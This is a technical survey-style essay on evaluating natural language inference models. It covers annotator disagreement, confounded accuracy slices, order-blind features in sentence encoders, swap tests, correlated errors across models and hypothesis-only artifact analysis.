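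Adding more control variables isn't always an improvement. Suppose long premises are harder for people to interpret, so annotators disagree about them, and the model then misses the disputed pairs. Controlling for disagreement would remove part of the effect of length. That helps when testing whether length matters apart from disagreement, but it would understate how much accuracy falls on long premises.

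### Metaphors, length and overlap

Several properties changed together in an experiment in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*. A language model rewrote metaphorical sentences from five inference datasets in literal terms, and seven other models labelled both versions. The table gives results for the best of the seven, Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to reason step by step. A higher edit (Levenshtein) distance means less overlap.

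| Dataset | Accuracy, original → literal | Edit distance | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPLI | 95.0% → 87.6% | 12 → 35 | 9.1 → 9.7 |
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% → 88.6% | 6 → 24 | 7.3 → 8.1 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% → 80.6% | 27 → 36 | 7.0 → 7.6 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% → 88.6% | 101 → 108 | 16.0 → 16.7 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% → 86.7% | 24 → 37 | 8.7 → 9.9 |

The literal versions were longer, had less overlap and were harder for the model in all five datasets. The paper concludes that overlap and sentence length affect accuracy more than metaphor does. But the rewriting changed overlap, length and metaphor at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them lowered accuracy.

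It sometimes changed the correct answer as well. In one pair, the premise changed from a woman being a fashion house's muse for seven years to her working for it as a model. The hypothesis still called her a muse. Qwen correctly answered that this didn't follow, but was marked wrong because the gold label was still entailment.

The sizes of the changes suggest that overlap explains the drops in accuracy better than length does. IMPLI had the largest drop in accuracy and the largest rise in edit distance, but the smallest rise in length. FLUTE's sentences grew the most, but its accuracy fell the least. With five datasets this is only a hint, and comparisons between datasets complicate it. Meta4XNLI has by far the longest sentences and, partly for that reason, the largest edit distances, but Qwen scored five points higher on Meta4XNLI's original pairs than on Fig-QA's seven-word sentences.

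A better comparison would change the wording while keeping length and overlap fixed. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, did this by replacing a word that occurs in both sentences with the same new word in each. They argue that poor generalisation doesn't fully explain the accuracy drops on many earlier test sets, because the rewriting also changed overlap or grammar. Models' accuracy on the *MERGE* pairs was close to their accuracy on the originals, but they often failed to label every version of a pair correctly.

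### Pairs that people disagree about

Some pairs have no clearly correct label, and a model's accuracy on them depends partly on who labeled them. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured this by collecting 100 new labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,599 pairs from MultiNLI's matched development set and 1,514 from SNLI, chosen because only three of the original five votes supported the gold label. To screen out careless answers, they tested workers on easy pairs before and during the job, and 40% of applicants failed the entry test.

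The new annotators' majority label differed from the gold label on 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one example, the premise describes a man seeing Adrin's hands cocking two pistols, and the hypothesis is "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols." The gold label is neutral, by three votes to two, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment.

The new majority label differs from the gold label for about 508 pairs, or 5.2% of the matched development pairs used for scoring. A model that always gave the new majority label would score about 95% on MultiNLI, even if every other gold label were right. The best fine-tuned systems score around 92%, which is close to that figure.

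The disputed pairs also account for a large share of model errors. Measured against the original labels, RoBERTa-large scored 67.4% on them, making about 520 mistakes. If it scored about 90% on the full set, as it usually does, roughly half of its errors came from these pairs, which make up 16% of the set.

Nie and colleagues grouped the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, measured as entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and highest when the three labels are equally common. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. They concluded that models had nearly solved the clear pairs, and questioned whether to keep comparing models on the rest.

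The choice of labels can even reverse a ranking. Madaan and colleagues tested six LLMs on the same MultiNLI pairs. The table combines some of their results with those of Nie and colleagues, who estimated human performance from a separate panel that gave 100 labels to each of 200 pairs.

| Labelled by | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 59.9% | 55.9% |
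| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 49.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Majority of the new panel | 66% | 86% |

All nine fine-tuned models that Nie and colleagues tested scored lower on the new MultiNLI labels than on the original ones, while five of the six LLMs scored higher. RoBERTa-large, for example, is three points ahead of the largest Llama model on the original labels and six points behind it on the new ones. A fine-tuned model may have learned how MultiNLI's original annotators settled doubtful cases, which would help only with their labels. But on SNLI the fine-tuned models did better with the new labels, so this can't be a general rule.

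RoBERTa-large seems to match people on the original labels, but it is more than 20 points behind them on the new labels, and Llama 3.1 405B is 16 points behind. A large panel's majority label is fairly predictable, so annotator disagreement doesn't account for all of the models' errors on these pairs.

Answers scored as correct can be doubtful too. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis says that there are no apologies about it. Llama 3.1 405B answered contradiction, which matches the gold label, but 48 of the 100 annotators chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction.

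Newer models that reason before answering have not solved the disputed pairs. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on ChaosNLI. After reasoning, the models scored 61–69% on the MultiNLI pairs. Reasoning raised accuracy for all seven on SNLI but lowered it for five of them on MultiNLI. When Chen and colleagues gave one model's written reasoning to another, the reasoning almost entirely determined accuracy, but how the second model spread its probability over the labels depended mostly on that model. Reasoning therefore helps a model settle on one answer more than it helps it estimate how people would split. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

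The same pattern appears outside NLI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models labelled texts for studies with fairly reliable human labels. Their average agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

A simple check is to recompute each slice's accuracy on the pairs where all five original votes agreed. About 58% of development pairs qualify, or roughly 1,160 per genre. If Slate's accuracy were no longer lower on those pairs, its disputed labels would be the likely cause of the gap. However, five votes are a rough measure of agreement. Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 unanimous SNLI pairs and still found some disagreement.

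### Telling mistakes from real ambiguity

Annotators may disagree because a pair has two reasonable readings or because someone made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by asking annotators to judge their own explanations. It used 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, which Chew and colleagues later analysed too. Four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

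In one premise, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per piece for preprints (advertising inserts). The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator chose entailment, apparently confusing cents with dollars, and another chose contradiction. Both later rejected the explanations they had given for their labels. The two who chose neutral, because the premise gives no maximum price, stood by theirs.

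The 500 pairs began with 878 different labels, an average of 1.76 per pair. After the annotators reviewed their own work, 749 labels were left, or 1.50 per pair. By this definition, about 15% of the labels were mistakes, and most of the variation remained. A stricter rule, which kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, left 642 labels.

This method can miss an error if the annotator makes the same mistake twice, and seeing other people's reasons may persuade someone to abandon a defensible reading. It is also slow, at about 41 hours per annotator for 500 pairs. Software can narrow the search for errors. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspect when given the explanations, 46 were errors, almost as many as the 47 found by counting the other annotators' votes. Over the full ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than the vote count.

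Asking annotators how sure they are is a poor substitute for measuring how often they disagree. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral. All five agreed on only 105 of them, and the majority chose entailment on 31. Average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous pairs and still 4.7 on pairs that split three to two, so many annotators were confident in readings that others rejected. The sample over-represents pairs whose label changes when a photograph replaces the caption, so these rates may not hold for all neutral pairs.

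### An effect that partly came from mixing datasets

Studies of disagreement can have the same confounding as studies of accuracy. Choi (2026) asked in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* whether words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" make people disagree more. These words change which inferences a sentence supports. For example, "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals bark. Choi used a program to find such words in the hypotheses of all 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, then compared the entropy of each pair's 100 labels.

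The measure of difference was Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random pair from the first group has higher entropy than a random pair from the second, minus the probability that it has lower entropy. Comparing hypotheses without negation or similar words to hypotheses with them gave a delta of −0.271 over all the data. Within MultiNLI alone, delta was −0.110, which would count as negligible under the convention Choi follows.

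More than half of the apparent effect came from pooling the two datasets. SNLI hypotheses rarely contain these words, and people disagree less about SNLI pairs, so the group without the words included many low-disagreement SNLI pairs. In a regression that included the dataset as a variable, these words were associated with about 0.03 bits more entropy, while the difference between datasets was about 0.25 bits. The maximum entropy is 1.58 bits.

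Even in the pooled data, these words account for only about 3.5% of the variation in entropy between pairs, and that figure includes some of the difference between datasets. Choi checked 300 of the program's decisions by hand and estimated that about 11% of the hypotheses it had marked contained no relevant word. If those errors fell mainly on high-disagreement pairs, even the pooled effect could be negligible.

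Nie and colleagues also pooled SNLI and MultiNLI pairs when they found the accuracy drop from 90% to 50%. Models score higher on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs than on its MultiNLI pairs, so part of that drop may reflect the mix of datasets in each group. Combining benchmarks to enlarge a small slice can distort a gap in the same way. Calculating the gap within each benchmark and then averaging the gaps reduces this risk.

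## Why models with symmetric designs may fail on the same pairs

Disputed labels can make very different models miss the same pairs, because any model that picks the other defensible label is marked wrong. A shared design may also lead to shared errors. Many sentence encoders process the premise and the hypothesis identically, then compare the two vectors using features that stay the same when the vectors are swapped. But entailment depends on order. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", but the reverse doesn't hold. If these designs lose information about order, the models that use them should all make more errors on pairs where order matters.

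### Three properties that go by the name "symmetric"

A model has a shared encoder if one network, with one set of weights, produces both the premise's vector u and the hypothesis's vector v. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015) call this a "Siamese" structure in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*. A shared encoder doesn't by itself remove the information about which sentence is the premise. Swapping the sentences only swaps u and v, and the rest of the model can still treat them differently.

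Order-blind features are comparisons that give the same result in both orders. The usual ones are the absolute difference |u−v| and the element-by-element product u∗v. If u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2), then |u−v| = (2, 1) and u∗v = (3, 2), and both stay the same when u and v are swapped. The signed difference u−v is not order-blind, because the swap changes it from (2, −1) to (−2, 1).

A classifier is swap-invariant if it always gives a pair the same label in both orders. One example is a shared encoder followed by a classifier that receives only features that don't depend on sentence order. Another is a rule that labels a pair "entailment" whenever the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors exceeds a threshold.

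InferSent has a shared encoder and two features that ignore sentence order, |u−v| and u∗v, but it is not swap-invariant. Its classifier also receives u and v themselves, as Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) describe in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*. In the example above, the classifier's input begins 3, 1, 1, 2 in one order and 1, 2, 3, 1 in the other. Each position has its own weights, so swapping the sentences can change the output. The CBOW and BiLSTM baselines of Williams and colleagues also include both vectors, and they use the signed difference rather than its absolute value.

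InferSent's way of using direction is still limited. Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Sentence Embeddings*, point out that its classifier is linear, so its score for each label has the form

score = a·u + b·v + c·(u∗v) + d·|u−v|

where a, b, c and d are learned weights. Swapping the sentences leaves the last two terms alone, so the score for the original order minus the score for the swapped order is (a − b)·(u − v). The model therefore handles direction by computing one weighted sum for each sentence and comparing the two sums. Such a sum could measure how specific a sentence is, which would help, since specific sentences tend to entail general ones. But the terms that compare the content of the two sentences can't contribute anything to direction. The MultiNLI baselines have a non-linear layer and avoid this restriction.

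By Sileo and colleagues' count, 12 of the 25 sentence encoders on the SNLI leaderboard in February 2019 used InferSent's combination, and seven more used a reduced version.

### What a swap-invariant classifier cannot do

Let g(P, H) be the label that a swap-invariant classifier gives to premise P and hypothesis H. Suppose P entails H but H does not entail P.

1. The correct label for (P, H) is entailment, and the correct label for (H, P) is something else, usually neutral.
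2. Swap-invariance means that g(P, H) = g(H, P).
3. If this label is entailment, the classifier is wrong on (H, P). If it is anything else, the classifier is wrong on (P, H).

The classifier therefore gets at most one of the two orders right. On a test set made up of such pairs in both orders, its accuracy can't exceed 50%, regardless of the quality of the encoder or the amount of training data.

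This limit applies only to one-way entailments. Contradictions hold in either order, and paraphrases entail each other. MultiNLI presents each pair in only one order, so a swap-invariant classifier could in principle label every pair correctly. It could even use sentence length to predict which sentence is the premise, since premises are usually longer.

A model that gives the same output when the premise and hypothesis are swapped may lose little accuracy on a benchmark. Sileo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on SICK, an NLI dataset of about 10,000 pairs, using InferSent-style vectors but only the features that ignore the order of the two sentences. It scored 86.6%. Replacing one of these features, the product of the two sentence vectors, with a version that depends on order raised the score to 86.9%.

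The proof also doesn't explain the best-known failures on high-overlap pairs. Neither "The doctors visited the lawyer" nor "The lawyer visited the doctors" entails the other, so the correct answer is the same in both orders and a swap-invariant classifier could get both right.

### Why similar vectors favour entailment

A better explanation for those failures is that order-blind features measure similarity. If the hypothesis is an exact copy of the premise, then u = v, every element of |u−v| is zero, and the correct label is entailment. CBOW ignores word order, so it also produces u = v for the pair about the doctors and the lawyer. Its classifier then receives the same kind of input as for an exact copy, even if it also gets u and v separately. A recurrent encoder gives the two sentences slightly different vectors, but the classifier still has to learn that a very small difference can change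 the label.

Similarity favours entailment only because most MultiNLI training pairs with full containment are entailments. The features make overlap easy to detect, but if most near-copies were contradictions, a classifier could learn from the same features to answer "contradiction" when the vectors are close.

In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) tested InferSent on comparisons in which only word order separates entailment from contradiction. They trained it on SNLI, where it scored 84.8%, and then generated 14,670 pairs for each of three types. The examples below all have the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man."

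| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | Bag of words | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| More/less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 49.0% | 45.2% |

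A bag-of-words model can't exceed 50%, because it represents the two hypotheses in each row identically. InferSent processes words in order but still scored no higher than 50%. It labelled most pairs with the same words as entailments, and it tended to label pairs as contradictions when the sentences differed by "not" or by "more" and "less".

Both tendencies match patterns in SNLI. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap, 50.8% are entailments, 40.7% are neutral and only 8.5% are contradictions. Pairs containing antonyms are contradictions 61.2% of the time.

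Features that ignore which sentence is the premise can't fully explain the failure on same-word pairs. In these pairs, an entailed hypothesis is an exact copy of the premise, so |u−v| is zero. For contradictions, |u−v| is nonzero with any encoder sensitive to word order, so a classifier using only such features could still separate the two labels.

Dasgupta and colleagues then retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, equal to about 7% of SNLI's training set. Its accuracy on new comparison pairs rose to at least 99.5%, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at 85.0%. They concluded that the training data, not the architecture, had caused the failures. The new test pairs came from the same templates as the added training pairs, so the result shows that InferSent can represent these comparisons, but not that it learned to use word order in general.

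### Swapping the premise and the hypothesis

Swapping the two sentences in each test pair shows directly whether a model is swap-invariant. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) did this with six models in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* and scored them against the original labels. A good model should do much worse on entailments after the swap, because most of them stop being entailments when reversed, but equally well on contradictions. Its accuracy on neutral pairs should change little, though some become entailments. For example, "I bought books" doesn't entail "I bought 5 books", but the reverse holds. A swap-invariant classifier would have exactly the same score on each label before and after the swap.

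The six models are CBOW, InferSent, DGA, ESIM, KIM and ADV. DGA is a sentence encoder that Chen, Zhu and colleagues built for the 2017 shared task and described in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference* (2017). KIM adds a database of word relations, such as antonyms, to ESIM. ADV is trained with a penalty for violating logical rules.

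| Model | Entailment, original → swapped | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 85.6% → 8.0% | 74.0% → 58.0% | 65.9% → 58.9% |
| InferSent | 88.0% → 8.7% | 85.9% → 68.2% | 79.5% → 71.2% |
| DGA | 85.4% → 42.2% | 71.1% → 65.0% | 70.0% → 61.9% |
| ESIM | 88.4% → 32.4% | 86.1% → 70.1% | 80.1% → 72.0% |
| KIM | 89.5% → 9.5% | 84.5% → 79.6% | 78.1% → 67.5% |
| ADV | 85.4% → 86.0% | 75.1% → 64.6% | 70.5% → 50.7% |

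None of the six models is invariant to swapping the premise and hypothesis. InferSent and CBOW almost never predict "entailment" after the swap, even though CBOW ignores word order within each sentence.

After the swap, InferSent could stop predicting "entailment" just because of the new hypothesis's length, without recognizing the direction of entailment. A sentence written as a premise is now the hypothesis, and it is often longer and more detailed than the hypotheses in the training data, where long ones tend to be neutral. InferSent also loses 17.7 points on contradictions, even though their correct label hasn't changed. This suggests that position-specific cues do matter, since a swap-invariant classifier would have avoided that loss.

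Unlike the other models, ADV labels reversed entailments as entailments just as often as it does the originals, and for the reversed pairs that label must usually be wrong. Wang and colleagues regard this as something to investigate, not as a sign of robustness. They interpret DGA's modest drops more favourably, but by their own criterion a smaller drop on entailments is not a strength.

They also tried swapping the premise and hypothesis in some or all of the neutral and contradictory pairs when training on MultiNLI. When all were swapped, InferSent's accuracy on a word-overlap stress test barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.6%, while ESIM's fell from 57.4% to 37.7%. Because the entailment pairs kept their original order, the swapping may have created a new shortcut, which is to rule out entailment whenever the hypothesis reads like source text.

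### Design or training data?

BERT also failed on most non-entailments in HANS, even though it has no separate sentence vectors to subtract or multiply. This is evidence against order-blind comparison as the cause of the overlap failures. The failures of SPINN and ESIM are weaker evidence because both models use differences and products. SPINN is a tree-based sentence encoder, and its classifier also receives the difference and product of the two sentence vectors. ESIM is a joint encoder, but *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) explains that it computes signed differences and products between each word's vector and a summary of the words aligned with it in the other sentence.

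All of these models were trained on MultiNLI, so the training data is the more likely common cause. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand training pairs greatly improved BERT's HANS scores without any change to its design. Runs of the same BERT model also differed widely on HANS, so the design alone doesn't determine the result. Order-blind features might still make the shortcut easier to learn, or harder to unlearn.

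The 2017 shared task can't show whether symmetric designs cause models to fail on the same pairs. All five teams used bidirectional recurrent networks and started from GloVe, a public set of word vectors, so any errors they shared could come from either of those. According to Nangia and colleagues, only TALP-UPC left out the product and difference features. Comparing it with the other teams would have been useful, but its published slice scores duplicate another team's.

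A proper test would require training two versions of one model on the same data, several times each. The two classifiers would have the same number of trainable weights, but one would receive only |u−v| and u∗v, while the other would receive features that depend on the order of the two sentences. The analyst would then compare their accuracy by overlap and label, testing each pair in both orders. No published experiment appears to vary only the symmetry and report accuracy on these subsets; the closest ones report overall accuracy.

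| Source | Change to the classifier's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Product only → signed difference only | 72.5% → 79.3% (SNLI) |
| Mou and colleagues | u and v → the same, plus signed difference and product | 79.3% → 82.1% (SNLI) |
| Chen and colleagues | u and v → the same, plus absolute difference and product | 69.7% → 73.5% (MultiNLI, matched) |
| Sileo and colleagues | InferSent's features → five order-dependent alternatives, all keeping u and v | 84.2% → 84.2–84.8% (SNLI and MultiNLI) |
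| Sileo and colleagues | Order-blind features only → order-dependent product | 86.6% → 86.9% (SICK) |

The first row is weaker evidence against order-blind features than it looks, because a product and a difference carry different information. Comparing the signed difference with the absolute difference would have been fairer. The last row comes closest to the right test, although its order-dependent version also has more features.

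In the shared-task ablation, adding order-blind features raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the matched set and 4.4 on the mismatched set, which Nangia and colleagues describe as a gain of more than three points. The features probably help by making the comparison easier to learn. Mou and colleagues note that a linear layer can already compute the signed difference from u and v, yet supplying it directly raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6%.

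The benefit also depends on the vectors. *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used sentence vectors from translation systems and got better MultiNLI results by just concatenating u and v than by using InferSent's features. None of these experiments shows which pairs account for the gains, so order-blind features could have raised overall accuracy while lowering it on high-overlap non-entailments.

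### Measuring shared errors

To find out whether two models fail on the same pairs, an analyst needs their predictions on each pair. ESIM errs on about 28% of MultiNLI pairs, and the best shared-task entry errs on about 25%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.28 × 0.25 = 7% of pairs, or about 690 of the 9,815 matched development pairs. The overlap could be as high as 25% if ESIM missed every pair that the better model missed.

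If a and b are the two error rates and j is the share of pairs that both models miss, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

It is zero for independent errors. The actual value of j for these two models is unknown, so the table uses three invented cases.

| Case | Both wrong | Compared with chance | φ | Share of pairs missed by either model that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
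| Independent errors | 7.0% | 1.0 times | 0 | 15% |
| Some pairs harder for both | 13.3% | 1.9 times | 0.32 | 34% |
| As much sharing as possible | 25.0% | 3.6 times | 0.93 | 89% |

The middle case shows why a positive correlation is weak evidence about design. Suppose 30% of pairs are hard, and one model misses 70% of them while the other misses 60%. Each model misses 10% of the remaining pairs. The overall error rates are still 28% and 25%, and the two models' errors are independent within each group. Yet the models both fail on 0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 13.3% of all pairs, nearly twice the 7% expected by chance.

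An analyst can test the effect of design by comparing how many errors different combinations of models share. Two sentence encoders with order-blind features should share more errors than one of them shares with a joint encoder of similar accuracy, and the difference should be largest on high-overlap sentence pairs. The best pairs for this test are those on which all the annotators agreed, because any two good models will share an error when the gold label is wrong.

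The analyst should also check whether the models gave the same wrong label. Each NLI pair has two wrong labels, so models choosing between them at random would agree half the time. Real agreement will be higher if one wrong label is more plausible than the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match.

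In one published count, NLI models seem to share almost no errors. For each of five models, Wang and colleagues collected the 400 swapped pairs that the model misclassified most often. Seven of the ten combinations of two models had no pairs in common, and the other three had five to seven. They concluded that the errors were specific to each model.

The count is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of pairs the lists were drawn from. Two random lists of 400 from a test set of 10,000 would share about 16 pairs, so finding none in seven comparisons would be less overlap than expected by chance. If the lists came from a training set of 550,000 pairs, chance would produce only about 0.3 shared pairs, so five to seven shared pairs would be a strong sign of shared errors.

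### Shared errors in current language models

Language models process both sentences as one sequence, without InferSent's symmetric features. They still share many errors, though the recent measurements of this overlap come from tasks other than NLI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a collection of benchmarks with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance, but they did so substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same base architecture or of similar size, which suggests that design plays some role. But models with the same base architecture may also have similar training data, and more accurate models had more correlated errors even across developers.

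In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though, on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An analyst therefore can't assume that a vote among NLI models will raise accuracy on a slice where they do poorly.

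Models' numerical errors are also highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation may reflect outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted from the available information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between 15 models' errors on rough numerical estimates. Measures less sensitive to extreme questions give 0.64 to 0.67. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers made little difference, so wrong reference answers weren't the main cause.

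However, some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* tested four pairs on difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both gave the same wrong answer on between 2.1% and 46.5%, depending on the pair. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites Gorecki and Hardt's finding that models differ enough that they rarely all exclude the same person.

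### Direction in current models

Symmetric comparison remains common in embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and clustering. Users usually compare those vectors by cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, found that a small embedding model strongly favoured shared wording over shared facts. In 99.6% of 8,327 cases, the model placed a near-copy with one fact changed closer to the original text than it placed a faithful rewrite. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which probably contributed to the result.

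Adeola then trained the model to place texts with the same facts close together. This goal is symmetric, but entailment isn't, because an entailed hypothesis may leave out facts in the premise. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the second doesn't mention the shirt. After this training, the gap in average similarity between entailments and contradictions on SNLI shrank from 0.224 to 0.085, and the accuracy of a simple three-label classifier using the vectors fell from 71% to 53%.

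Lost direction explains only part of the failure. The classifier received u and v separately, so it wasn't swap-invariant. Accuracy also fell from 87% to 70% when the classifier only had to separate entailments from contradictions, and contradiction doesn't depend on order. The training seems to have penalised any missing detail, which makes an entailed hypothesis look more like a false one. It also pushed nearly all the SNLI pairs towards high similarity.

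Prompted language models can have the opposite problem, changing their answer when the two sentences are swapped even though it should stay the same. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote inference pairs based on abstracts from category theory, a branch of mathematics, and checked whether models still found a contradiction after a swap. The models failed to do so in 49 of 495 judgements. The paper describes the total as five times 93 pairs, which is 465, so the failure rate is 10% or 11%, depending on which total is correct. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each experiment ran only once, so some answers might have changed on a second run even without a swap.

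A model can also pass a swap test by always giving the same answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested 18 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on short statements about relations. Some hypotheses were valid swaps, such as "Bob is a friend of Alice" for the premise "Alice is a friend of Bob". Others reused the premise's words to say something impossible, such as "Alice is married to Alice" for the premise "Alice is married to Bob". Twelve models detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions, and seven of those detected none.

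Llama 3.2 1B got 99.7% of the valid swaps right and none of the 4,957 contradictions, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. About 42% of those contradictions have doubtful labels. They assume that if A is next to B and B is next to C, A can't be next to C, but three people standing in a triangle are all next to each other. The model also missed all 2,869 pairs like the one in which Alice is married to herself, where the labels don't depend on that assumption.

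## Testing what causes a weak slice

A low score on a slice usually has several possible causes. An analyst can look for them by reading a sample of the errors, then test them with a hypothesis-only classifier, controlled changes to the sentence pairs and newly written pairs.

### Reading a sample of errors

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* manually sorted 100 mistakes from each MultiNLI development set by apparent cause. The mistakes came from a stacked BiLSTM, the most accurate single model in the 2017 shared task.

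| Apparent cause | Matched set | Mismatched set |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% | 28% |
| Negation | 13% | 12% |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | 14% |
| Ambiguous pair | 6% | 8% |
| Antonyms | 5% | 4% |
| Numerical reasoning | 4% | 4% |
| Premise much longer than hypothesis | 3% | 6% |
| Grammar or spelling | 3% | 4% |
| Unknown | 26% | 20% |

These causes are guesses, because the researchers inferred them from the sentences and the wrong label without changing a sentence to see whether the model's answer would change. In one pair, the premise says that Ohio Legal Services will receive a $200,000 federal grant, and the hypothesis says that Missouri Legal Services will receive $900,000. The model labeled the pair entailment, and the researchers classified the error as numerical reasoning. But a failure to distinguish Ohio from Missouri would explain the error equally well, and so would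 word overlap, since nine of the hypothesis's 14 words are in the premise.

The word overlap category is also very broad. It includes unrelated sentence pairs that the model labeled "entailment" because they share many words, and entailments that it labeled "neutral" because they share few. Most wrong answers of "entailment" or "neutral" could fit one of these descriptions.

Reading pairs one at a time can also miss shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. A cue such as "no" in a contradiction looks ordinary in a single pair, and a reader can recognize it as a shortcut only by counting how often the word occurs with each label across the dataset.

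The sample is also small. With 100 errors, a share of 28% has a 95% interval of 20–37%. The apparent doubling of length errors from 3% to 6% could easily be chance.

### Training a classifier without the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier tests for one kind of shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. The correct label depends on both sentences, so a model without the premise should do no better than always choosing the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses must contain cues to the label.

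Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 53.9% on the matched MultiNLI test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35% on either. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI.

The cues come from the workers' habits. Negation words signal contradiction, "some" and "various" signal entailment, and "because" signals neutral, since adding a reason is an easy way to write something that might be true. No single word accounts for much of the effect. "Because" appears in only 4.1% of neutral training hypotheses, and "nothing" in 1.4% of contradictions.

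Gururangan and colleagues then called the pairs that fastText got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and tested three joint encoders on each subset. DIIN, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other. These are the results on the matched set:

| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
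| ESIM | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" attributes most of the models' success to the easy pairs. Easy pairs do supply about 63% of ESIM's correct answers, but this is less striking given that they make up 54% of the set. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard pair wrong by definition, yet ESIM gets 59% of them right, so it must be using the premise. DIIN's lead over Decomposable Attention is also much larger on the hard pairs (8.3 points) than on the easy ones (2.3).

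The gap between easy and hard pairs probably overstates the effect of the cues. Mislabelled pairs tend to end up in the hard subset because they are likely to lack the usual cues for their assigned label. Pairs that people disagree about may also be concentrated there.

An analyst can run the same classifier on every slice. If it scored 58% on government text and 50% on Slate, some of the models' advantage on government text could come from more helpful cues rather than easier inferences.

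However, the easy and hard subsets depend on the classifier. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that T5-1.1-large, a much stronger model than fastText, reaches 61.7% on MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone. Some pairs that are hard for fastText therefore still contain usable cues.

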